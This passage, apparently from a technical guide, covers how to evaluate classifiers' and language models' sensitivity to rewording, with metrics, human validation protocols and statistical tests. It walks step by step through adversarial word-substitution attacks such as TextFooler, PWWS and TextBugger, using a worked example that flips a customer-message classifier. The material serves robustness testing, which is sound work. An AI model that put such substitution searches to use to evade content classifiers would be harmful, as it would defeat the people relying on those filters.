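TextFooler needs only the model's answers and their confidence scores, not access to its weights. The following example applies the method to the message "Please cancel my monthly subscription today", with invented probabilities. The classifier gives cancellation a probability of 0.96, refund 0.03 and change of address 0.01.

The program first deletes each word in turn and records how the model's probabilities change. If the answer stays the same, the word's score is the drop in the right answer's probability. If the answer changes, the program adds the rise in the new answer's probability to that drop.

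| Word deleted | Probability of cancellation | Probability of refund | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| subscription | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| today | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| monthly | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| please | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| my | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Deleting "cancel" changes the answer to "refund", so the score for "cancel" is (0.96 − 0.38) + (0.55 − 0.03) = 1.10. The program then drops very common words such as "my" from the list and starts with the word that has the highest score.

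For "cancel", the program collects up to 50 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.7 from an embedding designed for finding synonyms. Suppose these include "end", "terminate", "annul", "suspend" and "cancellation". A part-of-speech filter removes "cancellation" because it is a noun. The program then substitutes each remaining word into the message and compares the result with the original, using a *sentence encoder*, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If the minimum similarity is 0.85, "suspend" fails with a score of 0.83, while "end", "terminate" and "annul" pass.

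The classifier gives cancellation a probability of 0.81 in the surviving version with "terminate", 0.70 in the one with "annul" and 0.62 in the one with "end". None of the three changes the answer, so the program keeps "end", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "subscription". Two substitutes for that word pass the filters. "Plan" lowers the probability of cancellation to 0.41 and "membership" lowers it to 0.44, and both make refund the most probable answer. When several substitutes change the answer, the program picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, which here is "membership". The search ends after 12 calls to the classifier with "Please end my monthly membership today".

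The method is *greedy*, meaning that it picks the best change for one word before trying the next and never revises it, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions and recombines them. With the same filters, the genetic algorithm made a BERT model misclassify 12.0 per cent of reviews, compared with 10.6 per cent for the greedy search. The genetic algorithm made about 160 times as many calls to the model.

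The result in this example depends heavily on the filters. With a minimum of 0.80 instead of 0.85, "suspend" would have passed. If it had then changed the answer, the search would have stopped at the first word and recorded a success, even though the customer was now asking for a pause. The final message may also be flawed, because "membership" is a fair substitute only if the company uses it to mean the same thing as the word it replaced.

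PWWS and TextBugger are two other searches from the same period. PWWS takes most of its substitutes from WordNet. It first finds the best substitute for every word, then orders the replacements by the word's importance and how much damage its substitute does. TextBugger combines word neighbours with visible character edits, such as splitting a word with a space, swapping letters or using a similar-looking character. Testers therefore have to sort TextBugger failures to find out whether they come from spelling or vocabulary.

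These methods date from 2018 and 2019. In 2025 and 2026, researchers more often had a language model write the changes and then used people or automatic checks to reject the bad ones, as Lunardi and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues did for benchmark questions. Word-substitution search is still useful for stress-testing classifiers that output confidence scores.

### How often automatic changes alter the meaning

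Early researchers judged their own altered texts favourably. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, and the two labels matched for 92 per cent of film reviews and 85 per cent of SNLI pairs. They also reported faults. "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money", which uses the wrong sense of "show" and breaks the grammar. Replacing "kid" with "girl" can be harmless in a film review, but it changes the answer if the task is to decide whether "a girl is running" follows from "a kid is running".

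Morris and colleagues got a less favourable result by asking a stricter question. They argued that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match, so they asked readers to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of a rival program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". In one altered film review, "baffling" had replaced "riveting". The averages do not give the share of items whose meaning changed, but they show that readers were often unsure.

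Other evaluations of TextFooler also disagree. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared three attack methods and rated TextFooler the best overall. In one setting, people found its text slightly more fluent than the originals. In *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposed a competing method, people labelled only 71.5 per cent of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and one bad synonym can easily change the correct answer.

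*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) measured how often altering a text changed its correct label. The study ran five attack methods, including TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, against 19 fine-tuned models. On MNLI, the set of sentence pairs used in the experiments with 100 BERT models, the correct label changed for about 40 per cent of the texts with three of the methods and for a larger share with a fourth. On news articles sorted by topic, the range was 11 to 32 per cent. A poor synonym is more likely to change the relation between two short sentences than the topic of an article.

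GPT-4 supplied these labels, and Gupta and colleagues estimated that it was wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Such errors matter most when few items are invalid. If the correct label has changed for 5 per cent of items, and GPT-4 is wrong on 10 per cent of both the changed and the unchanged items, it will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent of all items as changed. The lower figures for news articles could therefore be mostly GPT-4's errors, but the 40 per cent for MNLI could not.

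People can also notice that a text has been altered without finding its meaning changed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, including originals and versions altered by nine attack methods. They recognized 60.3 per cent of the altered texts as the work of a computer. This matters for a spammer who needs to pass as an ordinary writer. The company can still use an odd but clear message to test whether the classifier labels it correctly, although a set full of such messages would poorly represent what customers send.

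### How invalid items inflate the result

Let v be the share of invalid items in a test set, f the rate at which a model changes its answer on valid items, and g the rate at which it changes its answer on invalid ones. The measured flip rate is:

(1 − v)f + vg

Suppose 20 per cent of the items are invalid because the rewording changed their meaning, and a model changes its answer on 5 per cent of the valid items and 80 per cent of the invalid ones. The measured rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20 per cent, four times the true sensitivity. A better model might change its answer on only 2 per cent of the valid items and, because it is more sensitive to changes of meaning, on 95 per cent of the invalid ones. Its measured rate is 20.6 per cent, so it looks slightly worse than the first model.

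Worst-case search makes the problem more serious because it selects the changes that move the answer, and changes of meaning are the most likely to do so. If 10 per cent of the candidates are invalid, and the model flips on 60 per cent of those but only 3 per cent of the valid ones, then about 69 per cent of the flips come from invalid candidates.

Stricter filters sharply reduce the number of apparent failures. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. People then gave the altered texts an average rating of about 4. Across five datasets, the attack success rate (the share of initially correct items for which the search finds a failing version) fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. The tighter limit on word similarity accounted for most of the fall, and the grammar checker for almost none.

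Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a strict filter also rejects good rewordings, especially those that use quite different words for the same thing. "End my membership", for example, might well fall below a similarity of 0.98. A narrowly trained model is most likely to get these rewordings wrong. The stricter figure measures how BERT handles very close synonyms.

Gupta and colleagues report an even larger fall in TextFooler's success rate, from 94.9 to 6 per cent against one GPT-2 model on MNLI. Under their stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the correct label stays the same and the altered text gets past a detector trained to recognize such texts. They trained the detector on TextFooler's output, so the 6 per cent measures how well one particular defence works, and many of the excluded texts may have been valid.

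*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 attack methods to a group of standard language tasks and used crowd workers to filter out invalid items. The models of the time still did poorly on the items that remained.

### A protocol for checking the items

The most reliable check is to have people do the model's task on both versions without knowing which is which. The company mixes original and altered messages, and no labeller sees two versions of the same message. Three people label each message by purpose or mark it "unclear". A second group then compares each pair side by side and judges whether the change keeps everything that matters for sorting the message. The blind labels show whether the correct answer has changed, and the comparison catches changes that don't affect the label, such as a new date.

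In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage check of this kind for four classification tasks. GPT-4o made small, specified changes to the test items, and four people per item judged whether GPT-4o had applied the change correctly and whether the text was still fluent. In the second stage, people labelled the changed items without seeing the original labels. The team updated any label that had changed and rejected items that the labellers could not decide. It used control questions with known answers to screen out careless workers. The human checks cost 7,233 euros for about 6,800 finished items, or roughly one euro each.

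The first stage rejected 7 per cent of the rewrites in casual English, 25 per cent of the word replacements and half of the changes that swapped a plain word for one with a prefix or suffix. Even a capable language model's rewrites therefore need checking, though current models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, and a model might do better on rewrites it produced itself. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o produced a type of change and how well it handled that change, but using a different model to write the test is still a simple precaution.

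The company should report both the percentage of items on which the labellers agree and a score that corrects for chance, because the corrected score can look poor even when disagreement is rare. Suppose that two people each call 90 per cent of the items valid and agree on 90 per cent of them. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. *FLUKE* shows the same pattern. In its first stage, the chance-corrected scores were between 0.14 and 0.53, while on average 78 to 91 per cent of labellers sided with the majority.

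Rules for exclusion should be in writing before the labelling starts. A reasonable set is to drop a pair if:

- most labellers give the altered message a different label from the original
- most find either version unclear
- most of the second group say that the change affected something that matters
- most labellers disagree with the original message's recorded label.

Pairs whose label has clearly changed can be relabelled and used as a separate test of whether the model ignores changes of meaning. Odd spelling or grammar is not a reason to exclude a pair if the labellers understood the message. The third rule needs a practical definition, because a labeller may object to the loss of a "please" that makes no difference to a classifier that identifies a message's purpose.

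Customers do send unclear messages, so a test set limited by these rules to messages that every reader understands will give the classifier a better score than it will achieve in use. The company should publish the number of exclusions for each kind of change alongside the result. If it cannot check every item, it can check a random sample of 200 for each kind of change. If 10 of those were invalid, the estimated rate of invalid items would be 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

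### Natural and artificial changes

A tester with a limited budget has to choose which changes to include. Typing errors are the easiest to generate, but *FLUKE* suggests that they may not be the most revealing. Its score is the percentage of items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after a change. The following averages cover the three models fine-tuned for each task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), with about 100 items for most kinds of change. The tasks are judging whether a film review is positive, spotting contradictions in a dialogue and working out to whom a pronoun refers.

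| Change | Reviews | Contradictions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Punctuation | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Capitals | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Word replaced | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Active to passive | 9.3 | 9.0 | 37.2 |
| Casual English | 7.7 | 11.3 | 17.7 |

Casual rewrites changed the result about two to three times as often as spelling errors on all three tasks. Across all six tasks and all the models in the study, including much larger general ones, the averages were about 9 per cent for casual rewrites and 4 per cent for spelling errors. Negation had an even larger effect on most tasks, but it usually changes the meaning, so it doesn't test sensitivity to wording alone.

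A spelling error affects one word, while a casual rewrite can affect the whole sentence, so the size of the change, rather than its naturalness, may explain the difference in scores. To separate the two effects, a tester would need artificial and natural changes that alter the same amount of text. Each score is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 items. The 95 per cent interval for BERT's 4.0 per cent on misspelled reviews runs from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. The consistent direction across tasks is more convincing than any single score.

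The effect also depends on the task. Changing a sentence to the passive voice moves the names around, which matters far more for pronouns than for film reviews. Changing capitals had a large effect on a fourth task, finding the names of people and places, where an initial capital helps identify a name. It also hurt performance more than synonyms or paraphrases did in tests by Sengupta and colleagues. A pilot with 100 items of each kind would guide the company better than a general rule, and it should include casual and indirect rewordings even though they take more work to check.

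### When two test sets disagree

The same models can rank differently on two sets of valid rewordings. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released robot models that follow written instructions in a simulator, using the language part of the LIBERO-Plus benchmark and a separate set of paraphrased instructions, LIBERO-Para. The average success rate was 84.3 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and 70.9 per cent on LIBERO-Para, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.60. The model that came second on LIBERO-Plus came fifth on LIBERO-Para, although its results have not yet been verified.

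For three of the models, Wang and colleagues had followed the official procedure closely enough to allow a strict comparison:

| Model | Success on LIBERO-Plus wording (%) | Success on LIBERO-Para wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPI | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 67.0 | 51.2 |

OpenPI and GR00T-N1.7 swap places between the two test sets, and FastWAM is far behind on both. The gaps between OpenPI and GR00T-N1.7 are about twice the variation between repeated runs of GR00T-N1.7, and there were only three runs, so the swap is suggestive at best. A tester can expect large differences between models to hold on another test set more often than small ones. Anyone who claims that one model is more robust to rewording than another should therefore name the test set, and preferably use two sets built in different ways.

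This disagreement is the main reason to freeze the test early. Even an honest developer who sees the results first can find good reasons to prefer the set on which the new model does better. Before running any model, the company should store the final items with the source messages, the program or prompt that generated the changes, the random seeds and the exclusion rules. It should also state which set and which comparison will decide the outcome.

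Someone will still find a bad item later, usually while reading the model's errors. Deleting only that item biases the score upwards, because some of the items the model got right are also bad, and nobody reads those. The fair fix is to recheck every item of that kind without looking at the model's answers, release a new version of the set and rerun all the models on it. Developers who use the results to improve their training also need a second, unseen set made from different messages, because they can easily fit a model to a fixed list of rewordings.

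## How to measure what fine-tuning changed

To find out how fine-tuning affected its classifier, the company needs four results for every test message. It runs both the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned model on the original message and on its reworded copy, with the same instruction and the same scoring program each time. For any measure m of sensitivity, the change due to fine-tuning is:

Δm = m after fine-tuning − m before fine-tuning

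Several measures are in use. They answer different practical questions and can disagree about whether a model became more sensitive.

### One thousand messages before and after

Suppose the test set has n messages, each with one reworded copy. Let L be the number of messages on which the rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, and G the number on which it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The usual measures are:

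- absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy = (L − G) / n
- relative drop = absolute drop / clean accuracy
- right-to-wrong rate = L / (number of messages right in their original wording)
- flip rate = (number of messages whose answer changes) / n.

The following results for 1,000 messages are invented:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 780 | 920 |
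| Right when reworded | 740 | 820 |
| Right to wrong (L) | 70 | 130 |
| Wrong to right (G) | 30 | 30 |
| Absolute drop (points) | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Relative drop (%) | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| Right-to-wrong rate (%) | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Flip rate (%) | at least 10.0 | at least 16.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the right-to-wrong rate and both drops. But it also raised accuracy on perturbed inputs from 74 to 82 per cent, so customers who phrase things unusually now get correct answers more often.

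Perturbed accuracy is the figure to use for choosing which model to deploy. If a share u of messages has unfamiliar wording, the fine-tuned model's accuracy is 92 − 10u and the starting checkpoint's is 78 − 4u, so the fine-tuned model is more accurate for every possible u. The drop from clean to perturbed accuracy matters when the models are closer. A third model with 90 per cent clean accuracy and 86 per cent perturbed accuracy would be more accurate than the fine-tuned one if more than a third of the messages had unfamiliar wording.

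The absolute drop is also the amount by which the company's validation score overstates accuracy on reworded messages. For a customer, the right-to-wrong rate is the chance that a request that works now will fail when worded differently. After fine-tuning, that chance is about one in seven.

The flip rate measures consistency, so it includes changes from one wrong label to another. These changes don't affect accuracy but may send a customer to a different department. The table gives only a minimum flip rate because it omits them. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models had flip rates of about 19.5 per cent under the same kind of prompt change, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

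The two right-to-wrong rates in the table come from different sets of messages, 780 before fine-tuning and 920 after. Suppose both models are right on 760 of the original messages, and after rewording the starting checkpoint gets 66 of these wrong and the fine-tuned model gets 84 wrong. The rate on these shared messages rises from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent, which is a little under half of the increase in the table. Most of the remaining increase comes from the 160 messages that only the fine-tuned model got right, because it gets 46 of them (29 per cent) wrong after rewording. Fine-tuning has therefore made the existing correct answers slightly less robust to rewording and added new ones that are much less robust.

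### Several rewordings or instructions

With K rewordings of each message, the company can count how many change the answer. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) defines two measures based on this count: the share of an item's K variants that change the answer, and whether any of them does. Averaged over all items, the share estimates how often a typical rewording changes the answer. The yes-or-no measure identifies items whose answer changes under at least one rewording.

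*Worst-case accuracy* is the share of messages that the model gets right under all K wordings. If rᵢₖ is 1 when the model is right on wording k of message i and 0 otherwise, then:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ rᵢₖ

The attack success rate applies the same idea to a search, but counts only the messages that were right to begin with:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy after the search) / clean accuracy

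For TextFooler's attack on film reviews, described earlier, this gives (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6 per cent. A study that divided by all the reviews would report 74.5 per cent for the same result.

Both measures depend on the number of attempts. If every rewording has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, worst-case accuracy is 95 per cent with one rewording, 77 per cent with five and 13 per cent with 40. Failures tend to fall on the same messages, so accuracy usually declines more slowly than this, but it can never rise as K grows. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) therefore reports separate error rates for one paraphrase and for the worst of five. A fair comparison before and after fine-tuning should use the same number of rewordings for both models. For a search, it should also use the same candidate words, filters and maximum number of model calls.

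For reworded instructions, the common measure is the standard deviation of the scores. If M₁ to M_K are a model's scores on the whole test set under K instructions, and M̄ is their mean, then:

S = √( Σₖ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) )

Scores of 88, 90, 92 and 94 per cent give S = 2.6 points. Choi computes S for each training run and then averages the results. Averaging the scores first would make S look too small, because differences between runs in how each instruction affects the score would cancel out.

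Individual answers can be unstable even when S is low. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the model Gemma-2 with 12 instruction templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point. But when people checked its answers to 50 of the questions, they found that it got 14 per cent of them right with some templates and wrong with others. The standard deviation can also hide one very bad instruction among many good ones, so the lowest score belongs in the report too. In an extreme case that Sadrieh cites, Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt and 54.86 per cent with its best.

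### Misleading comparisons

A starting checkpoint that barely knows the task has little accuracy to lose. Suppose there are four categories of equal size, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Rewording lowers the starting checkpoint from 35 to 30 per cent and the fine-tuned model from 92 to 82 per cent. The absolute drop doubles, from 5 to 10 points. Yet the starting checkpoint lost half of its 10-point lead over guessing, while the fine-tuned model lost 10 of 67 points, or 15 per cent. This adjusted figure is:

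(clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

By this measure, fine-tuning made the model much less sensitive. Both figures are correct, but if they disagree, the starting checkpoint is too weak to support a general claim about how fine-tuning changed sensitivity. Ganesh and colleagues left 13 of their 41 models out of the discussion because models that scored near chance gave noisy and uninformative drops. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear pattern on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and attributes this to their difficulty.

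Ratios also become unreliable when the denominator is small. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a drop in accuracy they could undo by repairing a model's internal processing. One model's accuracy fell by only 14 points on 100 questions, and the 95 per cent interval for the share that one repair recovered ran from −625 to −64 per cent. Reports of a relative drop should therefore include the two accuracies.

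A scoring program can also mark an answer wrong because of its format. Before fine-tuning, the company's model might reply "This customer wants to cancel" when the program accepts only "cancellation". If some wordings produce such replies more often than others, the model will appear sensitive to wording. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output only the label, so this apparent sensitivity disappears even if the model understands the messages no better. To detect this, the company can report the share of answers in a valid format for each model and each wording, and have a person read a sample of the rejected answers.

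Format failures can greatly lower a model's score. When Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split or misspelled words in the instructions for programming tasks (in a benchmark described below), a Qwen model's success rate fell from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. The model often copied the broken spacing into its code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. This is still a failure, but a different one from misunderstanding the task.

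The scoring method can change a model's score even when every answer has a valid format. In *free generation*, the model writes an answer and a program extracts the label. In *likelihood scoring*, the program picks the permitted label to which the model assigns the highest probability. On a set of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6 per cent with likelihood scoring and 45.7 per cent with free generation, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 per cent with likelihood scoring and 85.9 per cent with free generation.

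Measured sensitivity can vary just as much with the scoring method. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of 28 points for Gemma-2 with likelihood scoring, but half a point when the model wrote its answers and a second language model judged them. For mathematics, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. Choi found that fine-tuning can even appear to raise sensitivity under one of the two scoring methods and lower it under the other. The company should score both models with the method its product will use, and try the other as a check.

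Accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. If rewording lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same, but the next small change may change the answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French inputs and found that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their probability estimates did not always degrade less. Recording the probability of the correct label helps the company detect these drops early and spot customer messages that need a human check.

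### Runs that can show whether narrow data are to blame

The drop may have grown from 4 to 10 points because of the uniform wording, but the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or training on any 4,000 messages could also have caused the growth. The second training set suggested earlier, with messages from phone calls, emails and chats, would help separate these causes, but its messages would also differ in length and subject.

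A cleaner approach is to reword the messages from the form, so that both sets contain the same 4,000 requests with the same labels. Each reworded message replaces its original, because adding it would double the amount of data. The rest of the training stays the same. The reworded training messages need the same checks for meaning as the test items.

If the varied training set contains the test's synonyms, a better result may show only that the model has seen those words. To check this, the company can keep half of the test's synonyms out of both training sets and score them separately. It can also train on sets with 1, 5, 25 and 125 phrasings per category. If the drop shrinks steadily as variety grows, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

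Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, since models with almost equal clean accuracy can react very differently to changed wording. Suppose three runs on the narrow set give drops of 8, 10 and 12 points, and three on the varied set give 4, 5 and 6. The starting checkpoint's drop is 4, so narrow training added 6 points on average and varied training added 1. The effect of narrowness is therefore 5 points. With only three runs of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for this effect is roughly 1 to 9 points.

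Choi uses a similar plan to compare training instructions. The training examples stay the same in every run, and the three seeds change only the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. Choi then repeats the main analysis, leaving out one seed at a time, to check that no single run is responsible for the result.

Some runs may fail altogether. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), one classifier reached a usable score with only one of four seeds. Dropping failed runs is reasonable if the rule for failure uses clean accuracy and was written down beforehand, but the number of failures belongs in the results.

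Saving several checkpoints from each run also helps, because sensitivity may rise early in training and fall later, which the last checkpoints alone would not show. If the narrow model learns faster, comparing the two models at the same clean accuracy shows whether they differ in sensitivity only because one has learned more of the task.

Averaging over checkpoints can also reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. With one checkpoint from each run, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. However, the average describes several checkpoints, and the company will deploy only one of them.

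### Could the difference be chance?

A model that samples its answers may give different answers to the same message. The company can measure this variation by running every original message twice. If 3 per cent of the answers change between identical runs, much of a 5 per cent flip rate after rewording is probably due to sampling. Wang calls this variation *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from testing one set of questions rather than another. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, which shrinks as more messages are tested.

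Comparing results message by message removes much of the noise, because some messages are hard for every model and in every wording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends basing statistics on these paired differences instead of the overall scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

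A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the change in the drop:

1. Draw 1,000 messages at random from the 1,000 in the test set, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each message drawn, take all four results together: before and after fine-tuning, original and reworded.
3. Calculate the two drops and subtract the earlier one from the later one.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the answers.

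In the invented example, the drop grew by 6 points. If rewording affects the two models independently, the standard error is √((0.0984 + 0.1500) / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, where 0.0984 and 0.1500 are the two models' variances of the drop per message. This gives an interval of about 2.9 to 9.1 points. The interval will be narrower if the two models tend to fail on the same messages.

When each message has several rewordings, the bootstrap should resample whole messages, each with all its versions, because versions of the same message are not independent tests. The bootstrap treats the trained models as fixed, so measuring how much results vary between training runs still requires training with several seeds.

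*McNemar's test* is simpler and compares two sets of right and wrong answers to the same items. It ignores items on which both are right or both are wrong. If rewording made no difference on average, it would help about as often as it hurt, so each change would be like a coin toss. For the fine-tuned model the counts are 130 and 30, which gives:

(130 − 30)² / (130 + 30) = 62.5

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The starting checkpoint's counts of 70 and 30 give a value of 16, so rewording clearly harms both models.

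These two tests do not show that rewording harms the fine-tuned model more. A common mistake is to conclude that the two drops differ because only the drop after fine-tuning is significant. The bootstrap above tests the difference directly. McNemar's test can compare the two models' answers to the reworded messages. If the fine-tuned model corrects 150 of the starting checkpoint's errors and makes 70 new ones, the test statistic is (150 − 70)² / 220 = 29.1, strong evidence that its higher accuracy on those messages is real.

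When there are few changes, it is safer to use an exact version of McNemar's test, which is based directly on coin tosses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a case where the choice of test matters even with 10,042 questions. Two models differed by 0.46 points, and the usual test gave a probability of 0.049 while the exact one gave 0.054. The benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

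To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent level, a paired test needs about this many items:

N = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference for a single item. In the example, σ for the change in the drop is about 0.5, so 1,000 messages are enough to detect a change of 4.4 points. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 4,900. Kotawala warns against taking the sample size from a calculator for unpaired groups and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. With several popular calculators, this gives only half the number needed.

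The pilot study in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) did not save the result for every item, so it could not run McNemar's test on its data.

### Searching through many word pairs

The company may want to know which synonyms cause problems. If it tests 200 word pairs at the 5 per cent significance level and none has a real effect, it can still expect up to ten false positives. Searching for the most damaging word pair in a robot's instructions carries the same risk.

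The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. *Holm's* method, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product that is not below 0.05.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) shows the effect of correcting for multiple testing, with four comparisons on 546 patient descriptions. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 descriptions, and the reverse was true on six. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.035, which Holm's method raised to 0.104. The uncorrected bootstrap interval excluded zero, so a reader who saw only that interval would have thought the difference was real.

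Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small samples nearly useless. In an exact test of a single word pair, six changes are enough for significance if all of them go from right to wrong. With 200 pairs and the Bonferroni threshold, 13 such changes are needed. If "cancel" appears in 300 test messages but "terminate" in only eight, no result for "terminate" can meet that threshold.

One solution is to find the five worst word pairs using half of the messages, then test only those pairs on the other half. Another is the *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It suits a company that wants a list of suspect synonyms for its staff to check and can tolerate a few false alarms.

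### Separating wording from difficulty

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. They score every question under many wordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If pᵢ is the share of wordings on which the model gets question i right, then:

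total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A question adds nothing to the last term if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time. The *brittleness score* is the last term divided by the total.

In the invented example, each message has two wordings. Before fine-tuning, 100 messages have pᵢ = 0.5, so the wording term is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The total is 0.182, and the score is 14 per cent. After fine-tuning, the wording term is 0.040, the total is 0.113 and the score is 35 per cent. The score more than doubles although the wording term grows by only 60 per cent, because a more accurate model leaves less variation between easy and hard messages. If the wording term had stayed at 0.025 with the same total of 0.113, the score would still have risen to 22 per cent. A before-and-after comparison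 should therefore report the wording term as well as the score.

Romanou and colleagues applied the method to eight general models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The scores depend on which wording changes are tested, and harsher changes would raise them. The scores also include any random variation between runs, because the researchers ran each wording only once. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

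None of these models had narrow fine-tuning for the test, so they show how much sensitivity to expect without it. These are the average drops for the commercial models, in points:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrase, new words | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase, new sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 |

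GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse. The typos were severe, because the software gave every word a 50 per cent chance of containing one. Romanou and colleagues note that the paraphrases may have been too easy, since GPT-4o wrote them.

Newer models show similar losses. When Zhu and colleagues put a keyboard typo in one word in ten, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tasks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent, though the test used only 100 questions per task. In *Brittlebench*, however, reasoning step by step slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

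*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific problems spread over several turns. Replacing scientific terms with equivalent ones lowered the average success rate by about 3.4 points when the change came early and 9.6 when it came late.

Newer versions of these models exist, and their drops were measured on harder questions than sorting customer messages. Their results still show that a loss of several points under heavy typing errors is not, by itself, evidence of damage from fine-tuning. For a closer baseline, the company can run a current general model on its own 1,000 messages and their reworded copies, with the categories listed in the instruction. If that model loses 2 points where the fine-tuned one loses 10, the rewordings are probably fair and the fine-tuned model has a problem of its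 own. If both lose 10, the company should recheck the test items before changing the training data.

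## Does fine-tuning raise or lower sensitivity?

The results of published comparisons conflict. Choi found that fine-tuning a small model with one fixed instruction cut its sensitivity to other instructions by about 70 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks succeeded 12.6 percentage points more often against fine-tuned classifiers than against the models they were fine-tuned from.

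The two studies changed different parts of the input, started from different models and used different measures, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Some of the published figures also come from tests that don't suit the models, which matters more than the choice of measure.

### Rewording the instruction

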